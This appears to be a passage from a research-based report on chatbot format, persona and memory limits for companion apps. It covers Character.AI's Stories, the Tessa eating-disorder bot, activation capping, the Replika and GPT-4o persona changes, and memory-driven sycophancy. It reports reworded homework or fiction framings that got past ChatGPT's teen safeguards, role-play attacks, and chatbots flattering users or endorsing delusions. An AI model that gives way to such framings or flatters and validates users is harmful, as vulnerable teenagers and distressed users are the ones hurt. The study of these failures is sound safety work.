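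### Character.AI's move to Stories

In the best-known case, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day in the meantime and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Character.AI also announced a new age-checking system. At the time, it faced several lawsuits, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and six other companies.

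The company's explanation supports format limits over content filters. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". About 10% of its 20 million users stood to lose open-ended chat.

TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the phase-out of open-ended chat for teens began in the United States on 24 November. The replacement, Stories, launched the next day. The company described it as a guided way to create fiction "in lieu of open-ended chat", according to *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. A teenager picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that the company promised not to reuse sensitive content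 from old chats in Stories.

Stories belongs in the fourth row of the table. Character.AI's users have created more than 10 million characters, too many for anyone to have written scenes for every combination in advance, so the model almost certainly generates them. The format removes the private, open-ended conversation between one teenager and one character, but a teenager could still grow attached to a character who appears in story after story. Nobody seems to have tested whether that happens.

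Kentucky has sued Character.AI. The state Attorney General's complaint alleges that the company removed only open-ended chat and left its other harmful features available to minors, and that the product lacks adequate content filtering. If the second allegation is right, Stories may also expose minors to harmful content, since the safety of a generated story depends on the filter that checks it.

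Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the announcement a good first step but told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. The two-hour limit eased the transition somewhat, though four weeks is a short time to end a relationship that may have lasted a year. Adults kept open-ended chat, and Jain objected in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that some of them are susceptible to the same design.

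### What happened afterwards

More than a year later, neither Character.AI nor independent researchers appear to have published figures on how the change affected teenagers' use and wellbeing, or on how many evaded it or moved to rival products. The available evidence is indirect. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* describes teenagers' unhappiness that November. Their unhappiness confirms that they valued the chats, but it doesn't show whether they were better or worse off a few months later.

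While Character.AI was preparing the change, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily invent one. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, makes the same criticism and cites anecdotal signs that young people were still getting in. A 15-year-old who registers as an adult gets open-ended chat and may also lose any other protection meant for children. The age-checking system should have made registering with a false age harder, but the company has published no error rates for it.

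Some users move to other products. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about Character.AI, has a category for posts about switching platforms, including posts about tools that users built to help each other switch. These posts can't show how many minors left because of the ban, since adults also post on Reddit and people switch for other reasons.

Account numbers don't show whether teenagers stayed, because an account can still be counted long after its owner stops using it. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to registered minors in November 2026. That is about 10%, as it was before the change, but the earlier figure counted users rather than American accounts.

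Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but its financial problems appear to predate its removal of teenage chat. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, from the chief executive's court declaration, that revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The figures don't separate teenagers from adults, so the financial effect of removing teenage chat is unknown.

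Minors could no longer chat after the change of mode, but the company still held their old conversations and, in the bankruptcy, put them up for sale with the platform. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to exclude children's conversations from any deal. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Researchers could then lose the chance to learn what the ban did. Daily minutes for each age group, before and after November 2025, would show how use changed without giving researchers access to the conversations.

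### Scripted and generative therapy chatbots

Mental-health chatbots provide the best-studied comparison, because researchers have run randomised trials of both scripted and generative systems. The researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Woebot was the best-known scripted system. Its staff wrote its lines, and a decision tree selected among them. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 70 young adults either Woebot or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. They reported in 2017 that depression fell more with Woebot (effect size 0.44), but anxiety did not differ between the groups.

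Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth College, generates its replies. In a trial that Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. The effect sizes were about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression and 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety.

These results don't establish that generative therapy works twice as well. People on a waiting list receive nothing, so almost any treatment looks better compared with a waiting list than with a useful book. Therabot's users also had more severe symptoms, which left more room for improvement, and they had twice as long to improve. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial tested a generative chatbot under human supervision,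 which few commercial products provide.

Li and colleagues pooled 15 randomised trials in a 2023 meta-analysis and found average effects of 0.64 on depression and 0.70 on distress. The generative systems did better than those that selected from stored replies. But few of the trials used generative systems, and those trials also differed from the others in their participants and comparison groups.

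In a more direct test run by Woebot's company, Campellone and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version for two weeks. The two groups were similarly satisfied, but the trial was too small and short to determine which version relieves symptoms better. The evidence so far suggests that scripted programs can help, that generative ones may help more, and that nobody has measured the difference well.

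None of these trials measured whether a scripted chatbot causes less emotional dependence than a generative one. The MIT and OpenAI trial didn't test this either, because people with assigned topics still typed freely and received generated replies.

### Tessa, a scripted chatbot that changed

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis developed its programme, and the company Cass ran the software. Tessa originally led users through prewritten lessons on body image. The team tested it on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder and found a small reduction in their concerns about weight and shape, with an effect size of about 0.2 after three months.

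The original Tessa had a weakness typical of guided exercises, which is that scripted replies don't always fit what the user has just said. When the developers reviewed more than 50,000 user messages, they found that Tessa sometimes gave cheerful, generic praise to someone who had just listed reasons for hating themselves. Staff had written these replies, so the developers could find the fault and change the script.

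In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association was closing its staffed helpline while continuing to offer a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot and published its replies. Tessa recommended counting calories, weighing in regularly and eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than the body uses. This is common dieting advice, but it is dangerous for many people with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within a day or so.

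The design had changed since the trial. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told the American broadcaster NPR that a systems upgrade had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. The association said it had not approved the change. People therefore believed they were using the scripted program that researchers had tested, when part of it could now generate sentences that no clinician had seen.

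A scripted chatbot has a finite library of approved messages, so a simple check could have caught this by blocking any outgoing message that wasn't in the library. The check requires no judgement about whether a message is harmful, and it would have stopped the first generated answer, even if that answer was sensible.

### What structure gains and loses

Open-ended chat lets a user keep rewording a request until the chatbot complies. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test of ChatGPT, which keeps open-ended chat for teenagers and relies on content safeguards. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs and self-harm from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes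 on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting them as homework, research or fiction, and got harmful answers to another 49.

The testers were trying to make the safeguards fail, so the final rate of 82% doesn't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI also objected that testers don't apply the method consistently to other companies' products. Still, a teenager who can only press buttons can't reword anything, so a fixed menu would have blocked this method completely.

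A structured format would also have blocked honest questions that its designers did not foresee. Teenagers also could not have used it to practise difficult conversations, as some in Namvarpour and colleagues' study did, because a rehearsal is of little use if someone else has written both sides. Common Sense Media advises against companion chatbots for anyone under 18, but it accepts that Character.AI could offer teenagers a space that felt free of judgement and might ease loneliness, though it considers the evidence on loneliness weak.

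Losing open-ended chat will probably affect some users more than others. Someone who wanted an adventure story can get nearly the same thing from Stories, but someone who had nobody else to talk to loses the part they valued, and may be the most likely to look for it on a product with weaker safeguards. Until somebody measures how often that happens, an operator can't assume that replacing free chat makes these users safer.

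### Deciding which tasks to move

An operator can make this decision separately for each task:

1. **Find out what people do in free chat.** Draw a random sample of users, take one conversation from each and sort the conversations by task. Sampling users instead of messages keeps a few very heavy users from dominating the result.
2. **Draft a structured version of each task** and check how many of the sampled conversations it could have completed. Set the pass mark beforehand, for example at 90%.
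3. **Look at the conversations that fail.** Someone who can't find the right ending for a story has lost little. Someone who can't report abuse may have lost their only chance to do so, so every screen needs a way to reach a person, whatever the task.
4. **Ask whether the user's own words are part of the benefit.** If they are, as in rehearsing an apology, keep typing and rely on other limits and filters.
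5. **Write the text in advance wherever possible.** Where a model has to generate it, keep the content filter and test the mode as a generative product.

The invented figures below show how this might work for 400 sampled teenagers.

| Task | Conversations | Structured version could complete | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure stories | 180 | 168 (93%) | Move to branching stories, with a filter on the generated text |
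| Homework | 100 | 41 (41%) | Keep typing, in a single-purpose tutor |
| Advice about friends and family | 60 | 21 (35%) | Keep typing with stricter limits, or withdraw the task and direct users to people who can help |
| Relaxation and sleep exercises | 40 | 38 (95%) | Move to a fixed menu |
| Distress or danger | 20 | 2 (10%) | Hand over to trained people |

The operator could move 220 of the 400 conversations, or 55%, out of free chat. It would still need another way to handle the 14 of these that the structured versions could not complete. The decision applies only to the version the operator tested. If a supplier adds a generative feature, as Cass did, the operator should switch that feature off until it has repeated the third and fifth steps.

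## Limiting the chatbot's persona

An operator that keeps open-ended chat can still restrict the character its users talk to. Persona limits have better experimental support than most format limits, but they are harder to enforce than a time limit and can distress people who are already fond of the character.

### Four things a persona limit can restrict

| What the limit restricts | What product design can enforce | What requires judging replies |
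|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to have feelings | An "AI" label on the screen, and no invented childhood in the character's description | Whether the chatbot says it is lonely, or answers yes when a user asks if it is real |
| Romantic or family roles | No "partner" or "sibling" setting, and no such characters in the catalogue | Whether a character listed as a friend starts to flirt, or agrees to be the user's mother |
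| Characters written by users | No character editor, or a fixed set of names and traits | Whether a user invents a new character by describing it in the chat |
| Warm or expressive manner | A plain default style, or a model trained to be less effusive | Whether a particular reply is too affectionate for the situation |

Design restrictions are most effective against user-written characters and least effective against warmth. An operator can remove the character editor, or have staff read each description once before anyone can chat with the character. Neither method works for warmth, because it is present in every sentence the model writes.

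Changing a chatbot's settings only partly restricts romantic roles. Replika sells a choice of relationships, including friend, partner, spouse, sibling and mentor. Its operator could easily delete "partner" and "spouse", but a user could still ask the "friend" to act as a girlfriend. The legal bans on persona features have the same gap between the roles offered in the settings and the roles the chatbot plays in its replies.

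### Why an instruction to stay in role may not hold

Operators usually write the persona into the system prompt, but its effect can weaken as the conversation grows. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes this to "attention decay", meaning that the system prompt has less influence on the model's calculations as the conversation continues. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that the same research found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. Llama 2 is old, and newer models may hold a role for longer.

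The other speaker can also change the chatbot's persona. When Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates between pairs of models, each model's style moved towards the other's, but GPT-4.1 nano changed easily and Claude Haiku less so. Debates between models are a poor substitute for conversations with people, but the difference between models is a good reason to test a persona on the exact model that will use it.

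An operator could repeat the persona instruction just before each reply, so that it is never far back in the text. This should help if the attention-decay explanation is right, but the operator would need to test it in long conversations.

### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot with no assigned character still has a persona, the helpful assistant from its training, and it can drift away from that persona too. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues reported a way to measure this drift in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these activations that would show how close the model was to its assistant persona.

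1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 answers.
2. Another language model checked which answers actually played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for those answers.
3. They also averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers, then subtracted the average for the roles. The result is the Assistant Axis.

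A separate statistical analysis of the roles supported this result. The direction along which the roles varied most was similar to the axis, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The roles fell in almost the same order in all three models.

The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experiences and requests to write in a particular voice. Practical questions and limited tasks kept them close to the assistant persona. A persona limit may therefore be least reliable in the emotional conversations where an operator most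 needs it.

Drift depended mainly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This suggests that changing the subject can restore the assistant persona without a context reset. In Mehta and colleagues' logs, by contrast, a chatbot's own earlier messages had the most lasting influence. Both findings can be true, because a user's latest message already reflects the conversation before it, and Mehta and colleagues measured delusional content rather than persona.

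To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping:

new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the reply's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. The researchers set τ near the average for ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

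Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 role-play attacks, which assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the models gave harmful replies at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter of the attacks would still work after a 60% reduction.

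The evidence for ordinary drift is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen gave more cautious answers. In another, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised serious distress. The researchers replayed the user's original messages, so these cases can't show how a person would have responded to the better replies.

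Capping did not stop Qwen from playing an assigned character, so a companion app might be able to keep its characters and still limit how far they drift. But the researchers did not test the largest commercial models or any model in reasoning mode. Capping also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which operators that rent a model from another company usually lack. Operators without this access have to rely on instructions, their choice of model and checks on the replies.

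### Changing the manner and keeping the subject fixed

Kirk and colleagues provide the best test of warmth, because they assigned the chatbot's manner and the conversation topic separately. They adjusted Llama 3.1 70B to five levels, from cold and formal to openly relationship-seeking. Each adjustment changed several habits together, including humour, claims of emotion and lived experience, and signs of personal interest in the user. The trial therefore supports limiting the chatbot's manner as a whole, but it can't show that banning claims to have feelings would reduce attachment if the chatbot otherwise remained warm.

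After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cool versions more. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Giving new users a cooler chatbot therefore seems to make it less appealing at first, with little other loss to them.

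The relationship-seeking versions also shifted participants' view of the chatbot from "tool" towards "friend" by 14 points, and made AI seem 11 points more conscious. Participants had signed up to talk to an AI, so an "AI" label alone is unlikely to cancel the effect of a warm manner.

The strength of the limit also matters. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, 0 is Llama's default manner and 1 is the warmest version they tested. Attachment was highest at 0.5, and they placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. An operator that removes only the most extravagant affection could move its chatbot from a level that puts people off to the level at which they become most attached.

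An extremely cold persona can also leave users feeling worse. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Among those who did, 15.8% of people with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% across the other versions. A plain, courteous manner seems better than either extreme.

### Characters that people choose

Companion apps offer thousands of characters, and some may be riskier than others. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults who used role-play companions, then followed 102 users for two weeks. In the first week, the 102 users chatted for about ten minutes a day on a research site, with characters based on 500 popular ones from Character.AI, and reported their mood with emojis three times a day. In the second week, they stopped chatting. They answered a depression questionnaire at the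 start, after the first week and at the end.

The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety: 57 were healthy, 12 were mainly anxious, 10 were mildly distressed and 23 scored high on all three measures. Chats with mentors and supportive friends improved mood in every group, by 0.25 to 0.75 points. In chats with romantic characters, mood fell by 0.12 points in the group that scored high on all three measures, stayed flat in the mildly distressed group, and rose by 0.30 in the healthy group and 0.82 in the anxious group.

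Deng and colleagues conclude that romantic characters pose a particularly high risk to vulnerable users, but these figures are too weak to show this. The fall of 0.12 could be due to chance, and the anxious group's mood improved more with romantic characters than any group's did with mentors or friends. Participants also chose their own characters, so the different results for each role may be due to the kinds of people who chose it. Operators have reason to watch romantic roles closely, but little basis for predicting whom a ban would help.

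The depression results have similar problems. Scores fell during the week of use in the two groups that started with the most depression, but people who score unusually high on one day tend to score lower the next time anyway. The study also reports that depression rose again in the mildly distressed group after use stopped (p = 0.04), but the published test statistic, Z = 1.05, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so this rebound may be due to chance.

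The transcripts are more useful for setting a persona limit. Characters rarely refused violent content and instead continued the scene in role. One participant from the most distressed group asked a character based on Walter White, the drug maker in the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the character chose death. That answer suits the fiction, but the system could not reliably distinguish a question about the story from one about the user's own life. In the sexual and hateful examples, characters refused without leaving their role, so an operator can ask for refusals that stay in character.

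A moderation classifier flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges, compared with 6% to 11% in the other groups, mostly for violence and harassment. Counting flagged messages would therefore have singled out the group with the fewest mental health problems. Deng and colleagues recommend that model developers test safety across many kinds of roles, and that each platform test the character prompts it uses. Testing only the default assistant would miss failures like the Walter White reply.

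### When a familiar persona changes

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for all users worldwide without warning. Chatbots that had engaged in it the day before now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February restore the old version.

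De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the negative share rose by about 11 percentage points. There was no such rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad, and 40 posts linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

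These posts show real distress, but not how common it was. Posting quadrupled, so upset users may have written more while contented ones stayed silent. In another part of the study, 120 Replika users imagined losing things they valued. They expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or game character, though less than a pet. The participants came from Replika's online communities, which probably attract its most committed users.

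An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues tested whether an option to undo a change would reduce users' mourning. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and randomly varied its effects. When the companion became cold, participants scored 51 out of 100 on mourning, or 39 if they could restore the old version. When the companion stayed the same, the option to restore it raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Participants were responding to a written scenario and may react differently to a real loss.

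ChatGPT users reacted similarly to a change of model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic, as Lin (2025) notes in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. The switch therefore worked partly as a persona limit, although OpenAI presented it as an upgrade. The backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). In early 2026, OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o that February, and users again described GPT-4o's successors as cold and robotic.

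*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protests. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users complained that they had received no notice, and others that they could no longer choose which model to use. An operator should warn people who depend on a model for work as well as companion users, because they also need time to prepare.

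*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, of the two changes, Replika's produced the stronger sense of loss. In both cases, users who saw the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes to companion products between 2023 and 2026, half of which operators made for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the 30, the researchers had enough Reddit data to compare the language of posts and comments before and after the change. On average, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by about 11% after a change, and the odds of anxious language rose by 10%. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain, since its 95% interval includes the possibility of no increase.

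The type of feature removed made a larger difference. When a change took away something that had supported the relationship, such as a romantic role or a particular model, the rise in the odds of suicidal language was 46% greater than after other changes. If 1% of posts had contained such language before, that difference alone would raise the figure to about 1.4%. Do and colleagues mostly selected changes that had already provoked complaints, so these numbers probably overstate the effect of a typical update. The data also come from posts in online communities, so we can't use them to estimate how many people were in danger.

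### Introducing a limit to new and existing users

New users have no earlier version of the character to miss, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people come to like a less warm one. An operator can therefore apply a persona limit to new accounts as soon as the limit is ready. Existing users need a transition, because the same change may feel to them like a rejection or a death.

Permanently exempting existing users, as Replika did, avoids that loss, but the limit then doesn't apply to the people most likely to be attached. The exemption may be reasonable for adults when the only concern is dependence, but it is much harder to defend when the old persona encourages self-harm or plays sexual roles with minors.

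In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the most attached. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor notice was associated with a worsening trend in depressive language over the following two weeks, but not with a larger immediate rise in distress. Only 10 of the 30 changes came with adequate notice, and nobody has established how much notice is enough. A few weeks would give people time to save conversations and arrange other support. The notice should explain what will change, when and why, and what will stay the same.

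Like a break reminder, notice of a change to the persona should come from the operator, outside the conversation. Replika's users learned of the change when their companion refused their requests, so they experienced a personal rejection as well as the loss of a feature.

None of these studies compared gradual with sudden change. Lowering a very warm character's warmth in small steps would take it through the moderate level at which attachment peaked in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Unexplained steps could also leave users wondering each day whether their companion had changed again. It is safer to make one announced change for each user, starting with a small group so that the operator can pause if many of them become distressed.

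Practical help during the transition may matter more than the announcement. In Do and colleagues' data, the odds of lonely language rose 49% more after changes without any such help than after changes with it. The help included exporting conversations, temporary access to the old version and mental health resources, and operators offered any of it for only 8 of the 30 changes. An operator can also keep everything the limit does not require it to remove, such as the character's name, humour and shared history. If it lets users return to the old version for a while, it should offer this only to those whose companion has changed, because De Freitas and colleagues' experiment raised doubts about the option.

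Some users will want a proper ending with the character. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recommends explicit closure that directs people towards human connection, and found that no major platform had designed such an ending. An operator that offers a final conversation should test what the character says in it, since companion apps often use goodbyes to keep people talking.

Other users will try to rebuild the character elsewhere. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes research on users who moved companions to other platforms or to models they ran themselves, where the original operator's limits no longer apply. Letting users export their conversations softens the loss but also makes this move easier. For most adults, that is probably an acceptable risk. For a child, the operator could provide the conversation history as a document and leave out the character's settings, which would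 preserve the memories without supplying instructions for recreating the companion.

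## Limiting memory and resetting the conversation

Chatbots used to have limited memory by default. The original ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words at once, as Nicholls and colleagues point out, so it soon lost the start of a long conversation. Some current models can process more than a million tokens, and several products also carry information from one conversation to the next. An operator that wants to limit its chatbot's memory now has to decide what to remove and when.

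### Four ways to forget

People use "reset" and "delete" loosely for four operations that leave different things behind.

| Operation | What the model can still use | What the operator may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the current context | Saved memories, if persistent memory is on | The old thread |
| Turn persistent memory off | Everything in the current thread, and in any old thread the user reopens | Old threads and saved memories |
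| Delete stored logs | The current context, and any memory saved separately from the logs | Backup or safety copies, for a limited time |
| Keep only selected facts | Those facts, without the conversation around them | The full transcript, unless the operator also deletes it |

ChatGPT can retain information after a user turns memory off or deletes a chat, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again. A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and the chat remains if the user deletes only the memory. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete both, along with any file that contains it, and disconnect any linked email account where it appears. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention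 this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but does not delete its source.

ChatGPT comes closest to a clean start in a temporary chat with personalisation off. The user must turn personalisation off before the first message, since the chat can otherwise draw on existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that these chats create no memories, although the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and its contents can enter memory.

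Users can also undo a reset, most easily by reopening the old thread, which brings back its context. If the operator has closed the thread, a user with a copy can paste it into a new one. Nicholls and colleagues used a similar technique in their experiment. They inserted a conversation of about 30,000 tokens through the developer interface, presenting another model's replies as the tested model's own, and the tested models continued the conversation.

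Someone using an ordinary app can only paste an old conversation's transcript into their own message, so the model has some indication that it did not write the replies. The pasted text is still in the context window and can influence the model's later replies. An operator can close an old thread to new messages without reading it, but needs a content filter to recognise a pasted transcript.

### What a reset would remove

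Estimates by Mehta and colleagues give a rough idea of what clearing the context might achieve. In their model of delusional conversations, the chatbot's baseline log-odds of endorsing a delusion are −2.57, a chance of 7.1%. Its earlier delusional replies add 1.09 on average, raising the log-odds to −1.48 and the chance to 18.5%, and a reset removes that increase.

The table also shows what happens if the user's latest message endorses the delusion, which adds 1.25.

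| Situation | Log-odds | Chance that the next reply endorses a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| New context, no delusional message yet | −2.57 | 7.1% |
| Old context, average influence from the chatbot's earlier replies | −2.57 + 1.09 = −1.48 | 18.5% |
| New context, user restates the delusion | −2.57 + 1.25 = −1.32 | 21.1% |
| Old context, user restates the delusion | −2.57 + 1.09 + 1.25 = −0.23 | 44.3% |

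This is an illustration, not a prediction, because the model assumes that a new conversation removes all earlier influence. The baseline also varied widely among the 19 people's chats, from about 3% to 15% within one standard deviation of the average.

A reset doesn't change the user's belief, because it clears only the text that the chatbot processes. If the user opens the new conversation by restating the delusion, the chatbot has a 21.1% chance of endorsing it, which is slightly higher than the average before the reset but less than half the 44.3% chance for the same message in the old context. On these figures, a reset weakens the chatbot's tendency to repeat itself, but the user can restart the loop with one message.

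A reset would reduce the chance of another endorsement more at some moments than at others. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, the influence of its earlier replies exceeded 2 units. At 2 units, the chance of another endorsement is 36%, and a reset would cut it by 29 percentage points instead of 11. An operator that resets every conversation after a fixed number of turns will usually miss these moments, because finding them requires a classifier that reads the messages.

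In the model, the chatbot's influence on itself halves about every two and a half replies, so ten consecutive replies without a delusion would remove more than 90% of it without erasing the rest of the conversation, as a reset would. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. An operator whose chatbot recovers reliably has less need for resets.

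### How memory affects agreement

Keeping a few facts instead of a whole conversation can make a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. The model then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject, given either no history, the full conversation, or only the facts that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it.

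The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if the model was right without any history but, with the history, chose the wrong answer that the user's misconception supported. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophantic answers, science and medicine | Sycophantic answers, moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
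| Facts extracted by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Facts extracted by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The other four models showed the same pattern. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

The main cause seems to be that the memory systems tend to store the user's claim and drop the chatbot's correction. For example, a system might record that a user thinks it is fine to read a partner's messages, but not that the chatbot explained why it isn't. When the chatbot in the original conversation criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep seems to keep more of the chatbot's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

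Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's facts with summaries of about the same length that covered what both speakers said. Sycophantic answers to moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model answered questions about past conversations slightly more accurately. Warning the model that its memories might contain misconceptions reduced the rate only to 26.5%. The model still gave about twice as many sycophantic answers with the summaries as with the full conversation. The summaries may also work less well over months of use, because the researchers' version had no way to resolve contradictions between old summaries and new information.

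On moral questions, Mem0 added an average of only 47 tokens, or about 35 words, to the prompt. A sentence or two about what someone believes may be enough to influence the answers, so a limit on message length would not stop them from undoing a reset.

These conversations were artificial, and each memory concerned the very question the model later had to answer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

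When the models received a profile distilled from a student's conversations, sycophantic replies rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations caused a 25-point rise, while the profiles made no significant difference. Neither the profiles nor the full conversations had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

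The comparison between profiles and conversations is flawed because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of the difference. The researchers also could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently. For some models, extra text of any kind seems to increase sycophancy. Adding unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised it by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

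Memory had little effect on GPT-5.1 in one study but strongly affected GPT-5.2 in the other. The kind of memory may explain this better than the difference between the models. The profiles in Jain and colleagues' study described a person in general, while the memories in Bensal and colleagues' study included an opinion about the question being asked. Operators should therefore be most careful about storing users' opinions and beliefs. A stored preference for short answers is much less likely to cause harm.

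There is less evidence about memory and delusions. Moore and colleagues replayed real harmful conversations to models without any memory system. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. They suggest that memory from other conversations, or the original system prompts, may have made the original replies worse. But they had chosen these conversations because the original replies were harmful, so new replies would probably have looked better anyway.

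### Memory and attachment

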